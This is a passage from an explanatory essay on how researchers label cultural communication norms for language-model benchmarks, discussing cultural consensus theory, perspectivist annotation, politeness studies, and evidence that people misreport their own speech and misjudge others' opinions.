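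It is hard to say what level of competence is realistic for communication norms. For true-or-false questions, the average correlation between informants is roughly the square of their average competence. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 to 0.46 among Lee and colleagues' hate speech annotators. If alpha is a rough stand-in for that correlation, their average competence was about 0.6 to 0.7, and each country needed about nine to 14 annotators to meet the standard above, but Lee and colleagues had five.

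### The assumptions and how to test them

All these calculations depend on three assumptions. First, every question has a single answer for all informants. Second, informants answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same things or happen to guess alike. Third, each informant is equally likely to know the answer to any question, which means the questions are about equally difficult.

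Labels for communication norms may violate each of these assumptions. Young and old annotators may follow different norms, so there may be no single answer to find. Annotators may also agree without knowing the answer, because they share a stereotype of their own country or misread the same awkward English sentence. Difficulty varies too, since it is easier to rule out an abusive boss than to choose between two polite ones. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that unequal difficulty did little harm overall. But they advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any one question, because that question may differ from the rest in ways that nobody can check. A dataset that scores language models item by item depends on those individual answers.

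The formula also assumes that people guess evenly among the options, which is doubtful when the replies run from mild to harsh. Suppose three annotators know nothing about the norm and choose at random among the middle three of the five replies. Any two of them will agree on about a third of the items, and the formula will give each a competence of about 0.41, almost the same as annotator 3 in the worked example.

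Later versions of the theory relax some of these assumptions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a version for answers on a continuous scale. Each respondent perceives the culture's answer with some error, which is larger for difficult questions and smaller for competent respondents. Respondents then turn this impression into a rating in their own way, perhaps favouring one end of the scale or avoiding both. This version fits ordered replies much better, since choosing a neighbouring reply counts as a smaller mistake than choosing a distant one. However, it adds two numbers to estimate for every respondent and one for every question, and three annotators provide little data for this.

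Researchers can test the first assumption, that everyone shares one set of answers. They put the corrected match for every pair of informants in a square table, with a row and a column for each person. If the assumptions hold, each entry is the product of the two people's competences, so one number per person explains the whole table apart from chance. Factor analysis finds the set of numbers that explains the most, then the set that explains the most of what remains, and so on. Each set's eigenvalue measures how much it explains. Romney and colleagues look for a first eigenvalue several times as large as the second, and for a first set whose numbers are all positive. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

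Weller's data from a Guatemalan town passed this test on one topic and failed it on another. Weller had asked residents which of 27 diseases were contagious and which called for "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction that many writers had described as a shared belief across Latin America. On contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and the 24 informants had an average competence of 0.82. All of them said that measles was contagious and arthritis was not. On hot and cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues then analysed only the 12 with positive values, in case they shared beliefs of their own, but found no consensus among them either. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine.

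This result is a reason not to assume that a norm exists. A researcher who recruited three people from the town and recorded the majority's choice would have obtained a "hot" or "cold" label for every disease, with no sign of a problem. Three people are also too few to test for a consensus, because they give three equations with three unknowns, which one set of competences will usually fit perfectly whether or not a consensus exists. Four people give six equations with four unknowns, so a bad fit can show up.

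A failed test may also mean that the group has more than one consensus. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, needed four sets of answers to describe the views of 2,105 American adults.

### Why matching the majority need not be knowledge

The 41 students' pooled answers were wrong about only one statement, that an actor named Burton played Spartacus in the film. Most of the students thought it was true. Their data had comfortably passed the eigenvalue test, but the method still treated this common mistake as the culture's answer. It also slightly lowered the estimated competence of any student who knew better. Romney and colleagues concede that researchers "can never guard against such errors completely".

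McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, argue that we should expect such errors when superficial information is widespread and better information is rare. They propose asking respondents both to give their own answer and to predict how others will answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. If A is right, 80% of people will choose it, and if B is right, a misleading clue will still lead 70% to choose A. People who understand this, but start out with no idea which answer is right, will predict on average that about 75% will choose A. If only 70% do, B is more popular than predicted, which points to B even though most people chose A.

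It is less obvious how this would work for norms. A norm consists partly of what people expect of one another, whereas who played Spartacus doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If more employees privately like blunt criticism than anyone predicts, bluntness will be surprisingly popular, yet bosses who expect it to offend will go on softening their remarks. On Bicchieri's account, this mistaken expectation helps to sustain the norm of softening criticism. McCoy and Prelec's second question would still be valuable for studying norms, because it separates personal judgements from perceived norms.

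Competence scores would also fail to show that the three students who agreed on how bosses should talk had never worked in an office. If a fourth annotator had worked in offices for 20 years and disagreed with the students, that person would get the lowest competence score of the four.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) show how much closeness to the majority can differ from knowledge. They applied the theory to 146 questions across 12 domains of the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five with more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). They also used six differently worded prompts to have ten language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answer as someone from each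 country would.

When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed people and language models together, some models had higher competence than the average person in some domains, but people scored highest in others, such as happiness and well-being, migration, and social trust. The researchers warn that higher competence means only closer agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge. A person with unusual but well-informed views will therefore score lower than a program that always gives a country's most typical answer.

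This is especially clear for some of the questions on happiness and well-being, such as how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food or needed medicine in the past year. Such questions have no shared answer for members of a culture to know, and someone who truthfully reports going hungry in a rich country gets a lower competence score. Romney and colleagues limited their theory to shared beliefs and excluded personal preferences, and personal circumstances seem to fall outside it for the same reason. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula also drops the minus sign from any negative score, so a respondent whose answers consistently contradict everyone else's can appear highly competent. Romney and colleagues instead treat negative scores as a sign that the theory doesn't apply.

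In the more informative second part of the study, Pothugunta and Lalor worked out one set of consensus answers from the people and another from the language models, then counted how often the two sets matched after rounding.

| Domain | Same answer, less diverse countries | Same answer, more diverse countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Perceptions of corruption | 88.0% | 80.0% |
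| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| Ethical values and norms | 49.5% | 33.7% |
| Perceptions of science and technology | 48.0% | 36.0% |

The domains are not strictly comparable, because an exact match is harder on the science questions, which have ten possible answers, than on the corruption questions, which have four. Still, on the two domains that mention norms, the models' consensus differed from the people's on between a third and two thirds of the questions.

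The language models also tended to agree with one another more than people did. In 18 of the 24 combinations of domain and type of country, the first factor explained more of the variance among the models' answers than among the people's. Pothugunta and Lalor see this as evidence that models flatten the diversity of human views. The study's design may account for part of the agreement. Each model answered six times and several of the models belong to the same family, so their answers were not independent. On science and technology, the models agreed more closely than people did in both groups of countries, yet they were wrong more than half the time.

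### Language models as predictors of the pooled answer

If each member knows the norms only in part, the average of many members' judgements should be a better guide than any one member's. Strimling and colleagues used such averages as their standard when they found that GPT-4.5 predicted American norms better than any participant. The model's estimates differed from the averages by 0.68 points on a ten-point scale. The averages are themselves estimates, with a typical standard error of 0.32, so part of that small difference is noise.

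The participants had given their own ratings instead of predicting the average, which can make well-informed people look ignorant. If half of Americans rate a scenario 2 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5, and every participant misses it by three points, including those who know that the country is divided. A language model that answers 5 is right, although 5 is nobody's view and arguably not a norm. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* removes much of this unfairness by having 320 people and six language models estimate the norm for the same scenarios. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. Hybrid estimates were more accurate still, as expected if people and models tend to make different mistakes.

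Pooling several models without any people is less promising, because their mistakes are alike. Strimling and colleagues found correlations between 0.29 and 0.60 among the errors of GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the movies and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there, perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative even though it is the considerate way to talk during a film. For reading in class, GPT-5 was almost exactly right, but the other three were 2.6 to 5.7 points too low, so the models' average was 4.5, compared with 7.9 from Americans. Someone who inferred the norm from the models' agreement would have been wrong, as in the Spartacus example.

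*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) extends the test from the United States to the 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues surveyed. The models underestimated how much the societies differ, and some of the differences they predicted were wrong. A language model can therefore predict American averages better than nearly any American and still be a poor substitute for a panel of Koreans or Nigerians, because it tends to miss how their norms differ from other people's.

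## The view that one culture holds several norms

Suppose ten people from one country label the slide-deck item. Seven choose the third-mildest reply, in which the boss names the faults, and three choose the mildest. Under cultural consensus theory, the three would get lower competence scores, but they may be accurately describing how bosses talk in their own part of society. Perspectivists would therefore keep those three labels.

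Combining the labels can hide what the minority said. If seven of ten annotators choose reply 3 and three choose reply 1, a majority vote gives reply 3. Under Havaldar and colleagues' method, the mean of the ten choices is 2.4, and the accepted range, once rounded, admits replies 2 and 3. A language model would therefore be marked wrong for choosing reply 1, which three people preferred, and right for choosing reply 2, which nobody picked. The same thing happens with only three annotators if they choose replies 1, 3 and 3.

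### How disagreement came to count as information

People who build datasets for machine learning have usually assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, proposed two ways of dropping that assumption. A weak perspectivist collects labels from many people but still reduces them to one label per item, for example by giving reliable annotators more weight. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels and uses them to train and test models. By this definition, cultural consensus theory is weak perspectivism. Basile and colleagues favour the strong form partly for ethical reasons, because a majority's opinion can otherwise pass for objective fact.

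Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the differing views can't all be right. Slips of attention are errors and don't count as variation. The term suits communication norms because two replies to a neighbour may be equally fitting, and annotators who choose different ones need not disagree.

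Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) write in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that dataset builders often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator belongs to the community a remark is about and knows its context better than the other annotators do, the average may be the prejudiced label.

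Disagreement among annotators doesn't by itself show that a culture holds several norms. The three who chose the mildest reply have a norm of their own, in Bicchieri's sense, only if they belong to a group, such as a profession or a generation, whose members expect gentle criticism and think it right. If they are three unconnected people who happen to dislike bluntness, their labels are three personal judgements. Keeping their labels doesn't settle which of these is true, but taking a majority vote discards evidence that could.

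### Three ways of keeping disagreement

Researchers can keep the distribution of labels, each annotator's labels, or a label for each group. To compare these, suppose annotators 1 to 6 are under 40 and annotators 7 to 10 are over 60. Annotators 1 to 7 choose reply 3, and annotators 8 to 10 choose reply 1.

| What the researchers keep | Record for the slide-deck item |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Reply 3 |
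| Label distribution | Reply 1: 30%; reply 3: 70% |
| Labels per annotator | Annotators 1–7: reply 3; annotators 8–10: reply 1 |
| Labels per group | Under 40: reply 3; over 60: reply 1 |

With a distribution, researchers can test whether a language model knows how divided people are. One measure that Plank lists is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all replies of p × ln(p / q)

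Here p is the share of annotators who chose a reply, and q is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If one model gives the third reply 60% and the mildest 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If a second model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.15. A test against the majority label would score both models as correct because both give the third reply the highest probability, although the second gives far too little to the minority's choice.

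A distribution of labels doesn't show which annotators chose which reply. If three of ten annotators choose the mildest reply on each item about criticism, they could be the same three people every time or a different three. The same three would suggest a shared norm, or at least a consistent taste, while a different three would look more like chance. Distinguishing the two cases requires each annotator's labels.

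Keeping each annotator's labels separate also preserves that person's consistency, which a majority vote can destroy. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two sentences with similar content, where the majority labels only one as hate speech. This can happen when different people label the two sentences, even if each person would have labeled both the same way. The paper proposes a model that learns to predict each annotator's labels separately. On seven subjective tasks, it did at least as well as the models it was compared with.

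To produce separate labels for each group, researchers need to know something about the annotators or infer groups from their answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a method called NUTMEG that estimates annotators' competence and the correct answers separately for each demographic group. This is close to running cultural consensus theory separately for young and old annotators. Another method, Jury Learning, predicts how individual people would vote and lets a system's user choose the mix of people on the jury. A firm whose staff are mostly over 60 could choose a jury that is also mostly over 60.

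A group label can still hide a minority. In the example, annotator 7 is over 60 but chose the third reply, and the label for that age group doesn't show this. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that individuals share the typical judgement of their group. They also cite evidence that demographic traits explain differences between annotators on some tasks but not others.

Keeping a minority's labels also does not ensure that a model will learn them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model on a large collection of datasets with ordered labels. The models were generally worse at predicting annotators who tended to disagree with others, the people perspectivists most want to represent.

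### Politeness within one society

Linguists who study politeness reached a similar view. In *Gender and Politeness* (2003), Sara Mills argues that only the members of a particular community of practice can judge whether a phrase is polite for them. She objects to an older approach, which classified certain phrases as polite and counted who used them. A community of practice is a group of people who come together to do something, such as the staff of one office. Each person belongs to several, and the norms of one affect those of others. Mills also argues that members of the same community don't necessarily agree about which behaviour is appropriate.

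Mills cites a commentator in the British press who thought it vulgar for hospitals to call patients by their first names, although the staff presumably meant to be friendly. When another writer complained that British life had become brutal and discourteous, many readers wrote in to disagree. In a later essay, *Class, gender and politeness*, Mills challenges the assumption that politeness is the same for all groups in a society, and notes that people in Britain associate it with certain classes and genders. An annotator asked for "the British" way to address a patient would have to take a side in such disputes.

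Gino Eelen explained in 2001 why such variation is to be expected. According to *Evaluating evaluations* (Davies, 2018), he argued that people judge a new situation from habits and expectations formed in the past. People who grow up in the same society share much of that past, so their judgements are similar, but nobody's experience is quite the same as anyone else's, so the judgements also differ. Eelen adds that when people call a remark rude, they take a position on how others ought to behave, so their judgements aren't neutral in the way that a biologist's classification of insects is.

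Davies's own study shows that annotators could also give the same label for different reasons. It examined 338 comments on the website of the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, about a young woman who swore and made a rude gesture at a Florida judge during a bail hearing. Only four comments, about 1%, did not judge her behaviour negatively, and one of those called the judge a bully who deserved the gesture. Nearly all the other commenters agreed that she had behaved inappropriately, but Davies found that they thought so for different reasons. The commenters chose to write in and came from more than one country, so they are not a sample of any one culture.

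The same could be true of the slide-deck item. One annotator might reject the harshest reply because a boss should respect employees, and another because a boss should never lose composure. They would agree on this item but might disagree about an employee who calmly insults the boss. With only a few items per situation, researchers may see close agreement and miss that the annotators hold two different norms.

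Haugh (2007), in *The discursive challenge to politeness research*, argues that this approach to politeness gives researchers no clear way to establish what the people in a conversation took to be polite, and leaves little room for experiments or statistics. Haugh also cites studies in which speakers of British, Australian and American English described politeness in overlapping terms, such as consideration, respect and friendliness. People who share these broad ideas can still disagree about particular cases, such as the use of first names in a hospital, but the overlap suggests that such disputes don't mean they lack shared norms in general. This fits the wide agreement that Eriksson and colleagues found about everyday behaviour.

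### The annotator, the speaker and the addressee

A label can depend on the age and gender of the annotator who judges a remark, the speaker who makes it, or the addressee who hears it, and these effects are easy to confuse. Only a difference between annotators of different ages or genders, judging the same speaker and addressee, is evidence that age groups or genders within a culture hold different norms.

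In Korean, a child is expected to use polite verb endings with an elderly neighbour, who can answer with plain ones. The norm depends on the speaker's age, but Korean annotators aged 20 and 70 would presumably agree on both rules. Gender can work the same way. A Korean woman calls her older brother *oppa*, while a man calls his *hyeong*, and annotators of either gender know who uses which word. In these cases, researchers need to record the ages and genders of the people in the conversation, but not those of the annotators.

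Speakers may also face different expectations without any difference in vocabulary. Mills, in *Gender and impoliteness* (2005), argues that people often judge women's assertiveness to be impolite, partly because of a stereotype of women as nice, supportive and cooperative. This claim concerns the speaker's gender, and women may apply the stereotype to another woman's remark as readily as men do.

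If an item leaves out the speaker's gender, a researcher can mistake a norm that depends on the speaker's gender for a disagreement between male and female annotators. Suppose everyone in a country expects a male boss to choose the third-mildest reply about the slide deck and a female boss to choose the second-mildest, but the item mentions only "the boss". If male annotators picture a man and female annotators picture a woman, the men will choose the third-mildest reply and the women the second-mildest. A researcher who compared them would conclude that women have a gentler norm, even though both groups hold the same one.

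To avoid this mistake, researchers can state the gender of the boss and the employee, and show every annotator a version with a male boss and one with a female boss. If annotators answered the two versions differently, that would show that the norm depends on the boss's gender. If male and female annotators answered the same version differently, the annotator's gender would matter too. Varying the employee's gender in the same way would test whether the addressee's gender matters.

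Havaldar and colleagues' study covers eight relationships, but only husband-wife specifies both people's genders. Parent-child and grandparent-grandchild show who is older, while boss-employee, coworkers, neighbours, friends and strangers do not necessarily do so. Annotators have to guess the missing details, and may well imagine people like those they know. Differences between annotators by age and gender are therefore easier to interpret when the items describe the speakers fully.

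### Treating a nation as a culture

If norms vary between offices, classes and generations, a label for "India" or "Nigeria" needs justification. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations reported in 57 papers on language technology and culture. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to mark the boundaries of a culture, and 28% listed as a limitation that their way of dividing people was too coarse to capture variation within a group. Some also noted that they may have mistaken annotators' personal preferences for cultural ones.

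Zhou and colleagues think finer categories alone would not solve the problem. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create and display identities as they talk, at several levels at once. Someone may speak as a Mexican, as a member of a school clique and as the sceptic in an argument. The meaning of a style also depends on who uses it with whom. In one study they cite, Asian American teenagers imitated a foreign accent both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock classmates. A label that records whether the accent is appropriate "for Asian Americans" would not distinguish these uses.

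*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism after examining 20 cultural benchmarks from an anthropological point of view. The faults it identifies include treating countries as cultures, treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture, and assuming consensus where people disagree. One of the benchmarks puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. AlKhamissi and colleagues credit Havaldar and colleagues with extending cultural evaluation to conversation and style, but that dataset also has three people represent each country.

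Lee and colleagues' hate speech data support this criticism, since most of the disagreement had little to do with nationality. Nationality can still be informative, because people in one country often share schools, laws and news media, and averages can differ between countries even when people within each vary widely. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats nationality and similar categories as partial views of a culture. On that view, a label from three Nigerians is evidence about some Nigerians' norms, and researchers need more evidence before they extend it to the rest.

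Zhou and colleagues suggest aiming for localization, which means adapting a particular product to a stated audience. They argue that for a healthcare chatbot, differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality. Similarly, for a tool that helps managers write feedback, researchers could recruit people who have worked in the kind of office where managers would use it. Their labels would cover fewer people than country-wide labels, but it would be clearer whose norms they describe.

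### Objections to keeping every label

Perspectivists can accept several replies as right without accepting all of them. They therefore have an answer to critics who object that no model can fail a benchmark if every reply is right for somebody. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a painting of a bird could reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Similarly, ten annotators may be divided between the first and third replies and still all reject the one in which the boss calls the slides "horribly text-cluttered". Researchers can score a model against the distribution, or accept several replies and rule out the rest, provided they say where they set the cutoff and why.

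They can also score only the items on which people clearly agree. Basile and colleagues describe collecting at least 12 labels per item and discarding any item without a statistically significant majority. If a question has two possible answers, at least 10 of 12 labels must match to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Three annotators could never meet that standard, because they would all agree a quarter of the time even if they chose their answers by tossing a coin.

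In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a looser version of this approach on YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from the relevant country judged whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. For 362 comments, a majority saw a reference to gender but no two annotators agreed on its tone. One example was "man must hustle", which some might read as a description of men's lives and others as a rule for men. The researchers kept the individual labels but did not use these comments as reference answers when scoring models. This is a sensible compromise, but 306 of the 362 comments were Nigerian, so models were not tested on nearly a fifth of the Nigerian comments about gender, compared with 1% of the Indian ones.

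Another objection is that groups can be divided without end. Two genders, three age bands and six regions make 36 groups, so having three annotators in each would take 108 per country. Adding class, religion and profession would soon leave one person per group. Fleisig and colleagues advise considering beforehand which differences are likely to matter for the task, and recruiting accordingly. Statistical models can also estimate each group's answers partly from its own labels and partly from everyone else's, so that the estimate for a small group doesn't depend on only two or three people.

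*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to give the same labels instead of choosing demographic groups in advance. Models trained on these clusters predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately. The members of a cluster may share a norm, or they may only share a misunderstanding of the instructions or a habit of choosing the mildest option. Researchers could check by asking them what they think others in their workplace or family would approve of, and could stop dividing groups once the answers no longer differ.

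The hardest objection to answer is that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Basile and colleagues themselves list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical framework that divides the variation in labels among item difficulty, the annotator's general bias, passing noise, and the way a particular annotator relates to a particular item. It includes a test of whether one shared truth or individual truths better describe a task.

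Simpler checks can remove bad labels without penalising annotators for disagreeing with the majority. Researchers can show annotators the same item twice to see whether they contradict themselves, and include a few items with an obvious answer, such as a boss who replies in gibberish, to catch people who aren't reading. Neither check would detect an annotator who consistently misreads an English phrase.

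Asking people for their reasons can show whether an unusual label is a mistake or a real difference of interpretation. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) does this for unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast. People marked the cues behind each label, and the researchers used these cues to estimate how much of the variation came from error and how much from real differences of interpretation. In the slide-deck example, suppose one of the three people who chose the mildest reply explains that senior people in their company always hint. That is evidence of a minority norm. If another explains that they thought "might benefit" was an order, that is a reason to discard their label.

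## The view that people's judgements are weak evidence of the norm

Careful annotators can agree, give sensible reasons and still be wrong about how people around them talk or what those people approve of. If most members of a culture make the same mistake, recruiting more of them or keeping every label won't correct it. Sceptics can point to evidence that people misreport their own speech, misjudge what others approve of, and rate themselves by standards that differ between societies.

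### Reported and actual speech

In 1968, the linguist Peter Trudgill surveyed the speech of 60 randomly chosen people in Norwich, a city in the east of England. About half also took a test of how well they knew their own pronunciation. They heard 12 words, each in two or more versions, such as "tune" with and without a y sound after the t, and marked the version closest to how they normally said it. *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich* (Trudgill, 1972) compared their answers with the pronunciation they mostly used in casual speech.

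| Sound tested | Group | Claimed a more prestigious form than they used | Claimed a less prestigious form | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "ear" | Men | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| | Women | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Vowel in "road" | Men | 12% | 54% | 34% |
| | Women | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Vowel in "gate" | Men | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| | Women | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Y sound in "tune" | Men | 0% | 6% | 94% |
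| | Women | 29% | 7% | 64% |

Among people who misreported their own speech, women mostly claimed to speak more like the educated standard than they did, while men mostly claimed to speak less like it. Middle-class and working-class men made this error equally often, so class does not explain the men's answers. Only about 30 people took the test, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast between men and women appears for all four sounds.

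Trudgill attributes the men's errors to covert prestige, a value that people attach to local working-class speech without admitting it. When asked openly, people in Norwich criticised their own speech ("I talk horrible") and said they would like to speak properly. When pressed, many conceded that they perhaps wouldn't like to, because friends and family would think them foolish, arrogant or disloyal. Some younger women seemed to share this attitude. Half of the women under 30 claimed to use a less prestigious vowel in "road" than they actually did, and none claimed to use a more prestigious one.

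William Labov had earlier run a similar test in New York, where pronouncing the r after a vowel carries prestige. Of the people who seldom pronounced it, 62% said they normally did. They seemed to hear their own speech in terms of the norm they were aiming at, and Labov didn't think they were lying. If that is right, a false report of behaviour can still be good evidence of a norm. But the Norwich men had two norms. An open question about good speech brought out the standard, and only the mistakes in their self-reports revealed the local norm.

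Researchers have found mistakes in people's reports of polite talk too, although people probably know more about how polite they are than about their vowels. Linguists often study polite talk with a discourse completion task, a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks respondents to write what they would say. Golato (2003), in *Studying compliment responses*, compared Germans' answers to such a questionnaire with recordings of Germans responding to compliments in real conversations. *The Naturalized Role-play* (2022) summarises the main differences. Thanks appeared in the questionnaires but never in the recordings. Some people ignored a compliment in the recordings, but nobody did in the questionnaires. When speakers in the recordings agreed with a compliment, they always added a tag such as "ne?" ("right?"), which appeared only once in the questionnaires. Golato concluded that these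 questionnaires are inappropriate for studying actual language use.

The spreadsheet that Havaldar and colleagues gave their annotators is much like Golato's questionnaire, in that people respond to an imaginary situation with time to think and nobody waiting for an answer. Recognising a natural reply may be easier than inventing one, so annotators may do better than Golato's respondents. But they can choose only from five replies, which don't include saying nothing.

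Recordings also have drawbacks. A researcher might wait months to record a boss criticising a slide deck, and still not know how a grandparent would have phrased the same criticism. Recordings also capture only what people say, and as the Ik showed, people can have a norm they rarely follow. Golato's later book sets out the advantages and disadvantages of questionnaires, role plays, field observations and recordings, according to a review on LINGUIST List.

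### Personal judgement and perceived norm

People who know how others in their culture talk may still misjudge what they think. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the 29 others.

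The men answered anonymously whether they agreed with several statements about the labour market, including "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home." They then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed with that statement, and the researchers gave a $20 gift card for the closest guess. 87% of the men agreed with it, but about three quarters underestimated how many others did. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the share who agreed.

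The men might have told the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues let half of the online sample answer without revealing their opinion. These men saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Some lists included women's right to work and others did not, so the difference between the average counts gave the share who supported it. That share was 80%, almost the same as from the direct question.

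Counting underestimates may make the error look more one-sided than it is, because when the true share is 87%, a careless guess is far more likely to be too low than too high. But the mistaken beliefs affected what the men did. The researchers told a random half of the Riyadh men how many people in their session had agreed. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, versus 23% of the uninformed men. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men's wives.

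Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives made only small errors on average. People may therefore know a norm better if they talk about it openly. Employees often hear their bosses' criticism but may seldom tell one another which wording they would have preferred.

The question asked also matters, because a group can misjudge opinion on one aspect of a subject without misjudging it on all of them. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. Both groups underestimated support for women's employment, much as the married men had, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's employment affects the family.

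*How Are Gender Norms Perceived* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) found that people around the world misjudge how much others support women's basic rights and affirmative action. About 66,000 people in 60 countries took part, according to the Stanford King Center's *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms*. In less gender-equal countries, people underestimated support for both, especially among men. In more equal countries, they also underestimated support for basic rights but overestimated support for affirmative action, especially among women. A 2024 version of the paper attributes these patterns mainly to gender stereotypes and to people giving minority views too much weight.

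But people can misjudge how common a view is and still label the norm correctly. A man who guesses that 60% of his neighbours agree, when 87% do, has still identified the majority view. The label could be wrong only when the error is large enough to make a minority look like a majority, or when opinion is closely divided.

### The standard of comparison

People's descriptions of themselves can also be accurate by local standards but misleading when compared across countries. Suppose the average man is 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another. A man of 5'9" in the first may call himself tall, while a man of 5'11" in the second calls himself short. A researcher who compared only their answers would conclude that the shorter man was taller. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales*. A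 Likert scale asks people how strongly they agree with a statement.

Heine and colleagues wanted to explain why survey results conflict with scholars' descriptions of East Asians. Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as less independent and more interdependent than North Americans, meaning more concerned with relationships and obligations to others. But only 42 of the 76 survey comparisons the researchers found pointed in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. The researchers then asked 14 university specialists on Japan about 23 statements from a standard questionnaire. On every statement, most of the specialists expected Japanese and North Americans to differ in the way scholars usually describe.

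The researchers gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person completed it three times, once with no stated comparison, once with "Compared to most Japanese" at the start of each statement, and once with "Compared to most North Americans". The table shows the results for the 16 statements on which the specialists agreed most strongly.

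| People compared themselves with | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| People from the other country | Canadians higher | Japanese higher |
| People from their own country | No significant difference | Canadians higher |

The expected differences appeared in full only when people compared themselves with people in the other country. When they compared themselves with people in their own country, one difference disappeared and the other reversed. The reversal is probably due to who took part, since Canadians who move to Japan and Japanese who study in Canada may not be typical of people in their home countries.

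Participants may have repeated stereotypes when told to think about the other country, so Heine and colleagues also analysed earlier questionnaires that mentioned no comparison. Canadians of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than Canadians of Asian descent. Japanese people who had spent time in a Western country differed in the same way from those who hadn't. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese people on both traits. So the expected pattern was clearer within each country, where people presumably judge themselves by similar standards, than between the two.

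Later evidence is mixed. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us* supports the effect. Behaviour and demographic traits that should predict a country's conscientiousness correlated strongly with people's impressions of national character but not with their ratings of themselves. But *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research* finds that people in richer countries place themselves higher on the social scale, a link the effect does not predict. Perhaps people know roughly how rich their country is but have little idea how its bosses compare with bosses abroad. Heine and colleagues expected some questions to be more vulnerable to the effect than others.

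They recommend concrete response options, which the slide-deck item provides. A Dutch annotator who is asked whether Dutch bosses are direct may compare them with other Dutch bosses and answer "about average". When Dutch and Japanese annotators choose among five fully worded replies, they are at least judging the same sentences. The reference-group effect is therefore a stronger objection to surveys in which people rate their own directness than to these labels.

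### Norms as expectations

The seriousness of the errors about other people's opinions depends on what a norm is. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bicchieri treats several kinds of norms as rules that people prefer to follow only under certain conditions, which differ by kind.

Suppose a boss always softens criticism. She is following a personal conviction or a habit if she would do so even if every other boss were blunt and nobody minded. She is following what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm if she would stop if other bosses did, whatever anyone approved of. She is following a social norm if she softens criticism only because she expects other bosses to do it and believes that people think she should. She might choose the same reply in the slide-deck item in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what she expects of others and find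 out whether she would act differently if those expectations changed.

The Saudi experiment came close to doing this. When the researchers corrected the men's beliefs about other men's opinions, some of the men changed what they did. Since most had supported women working from the start, the most likely explanation is that their actions had depended partly on what they thought other men approved of, as Bicchieri's account predicts.

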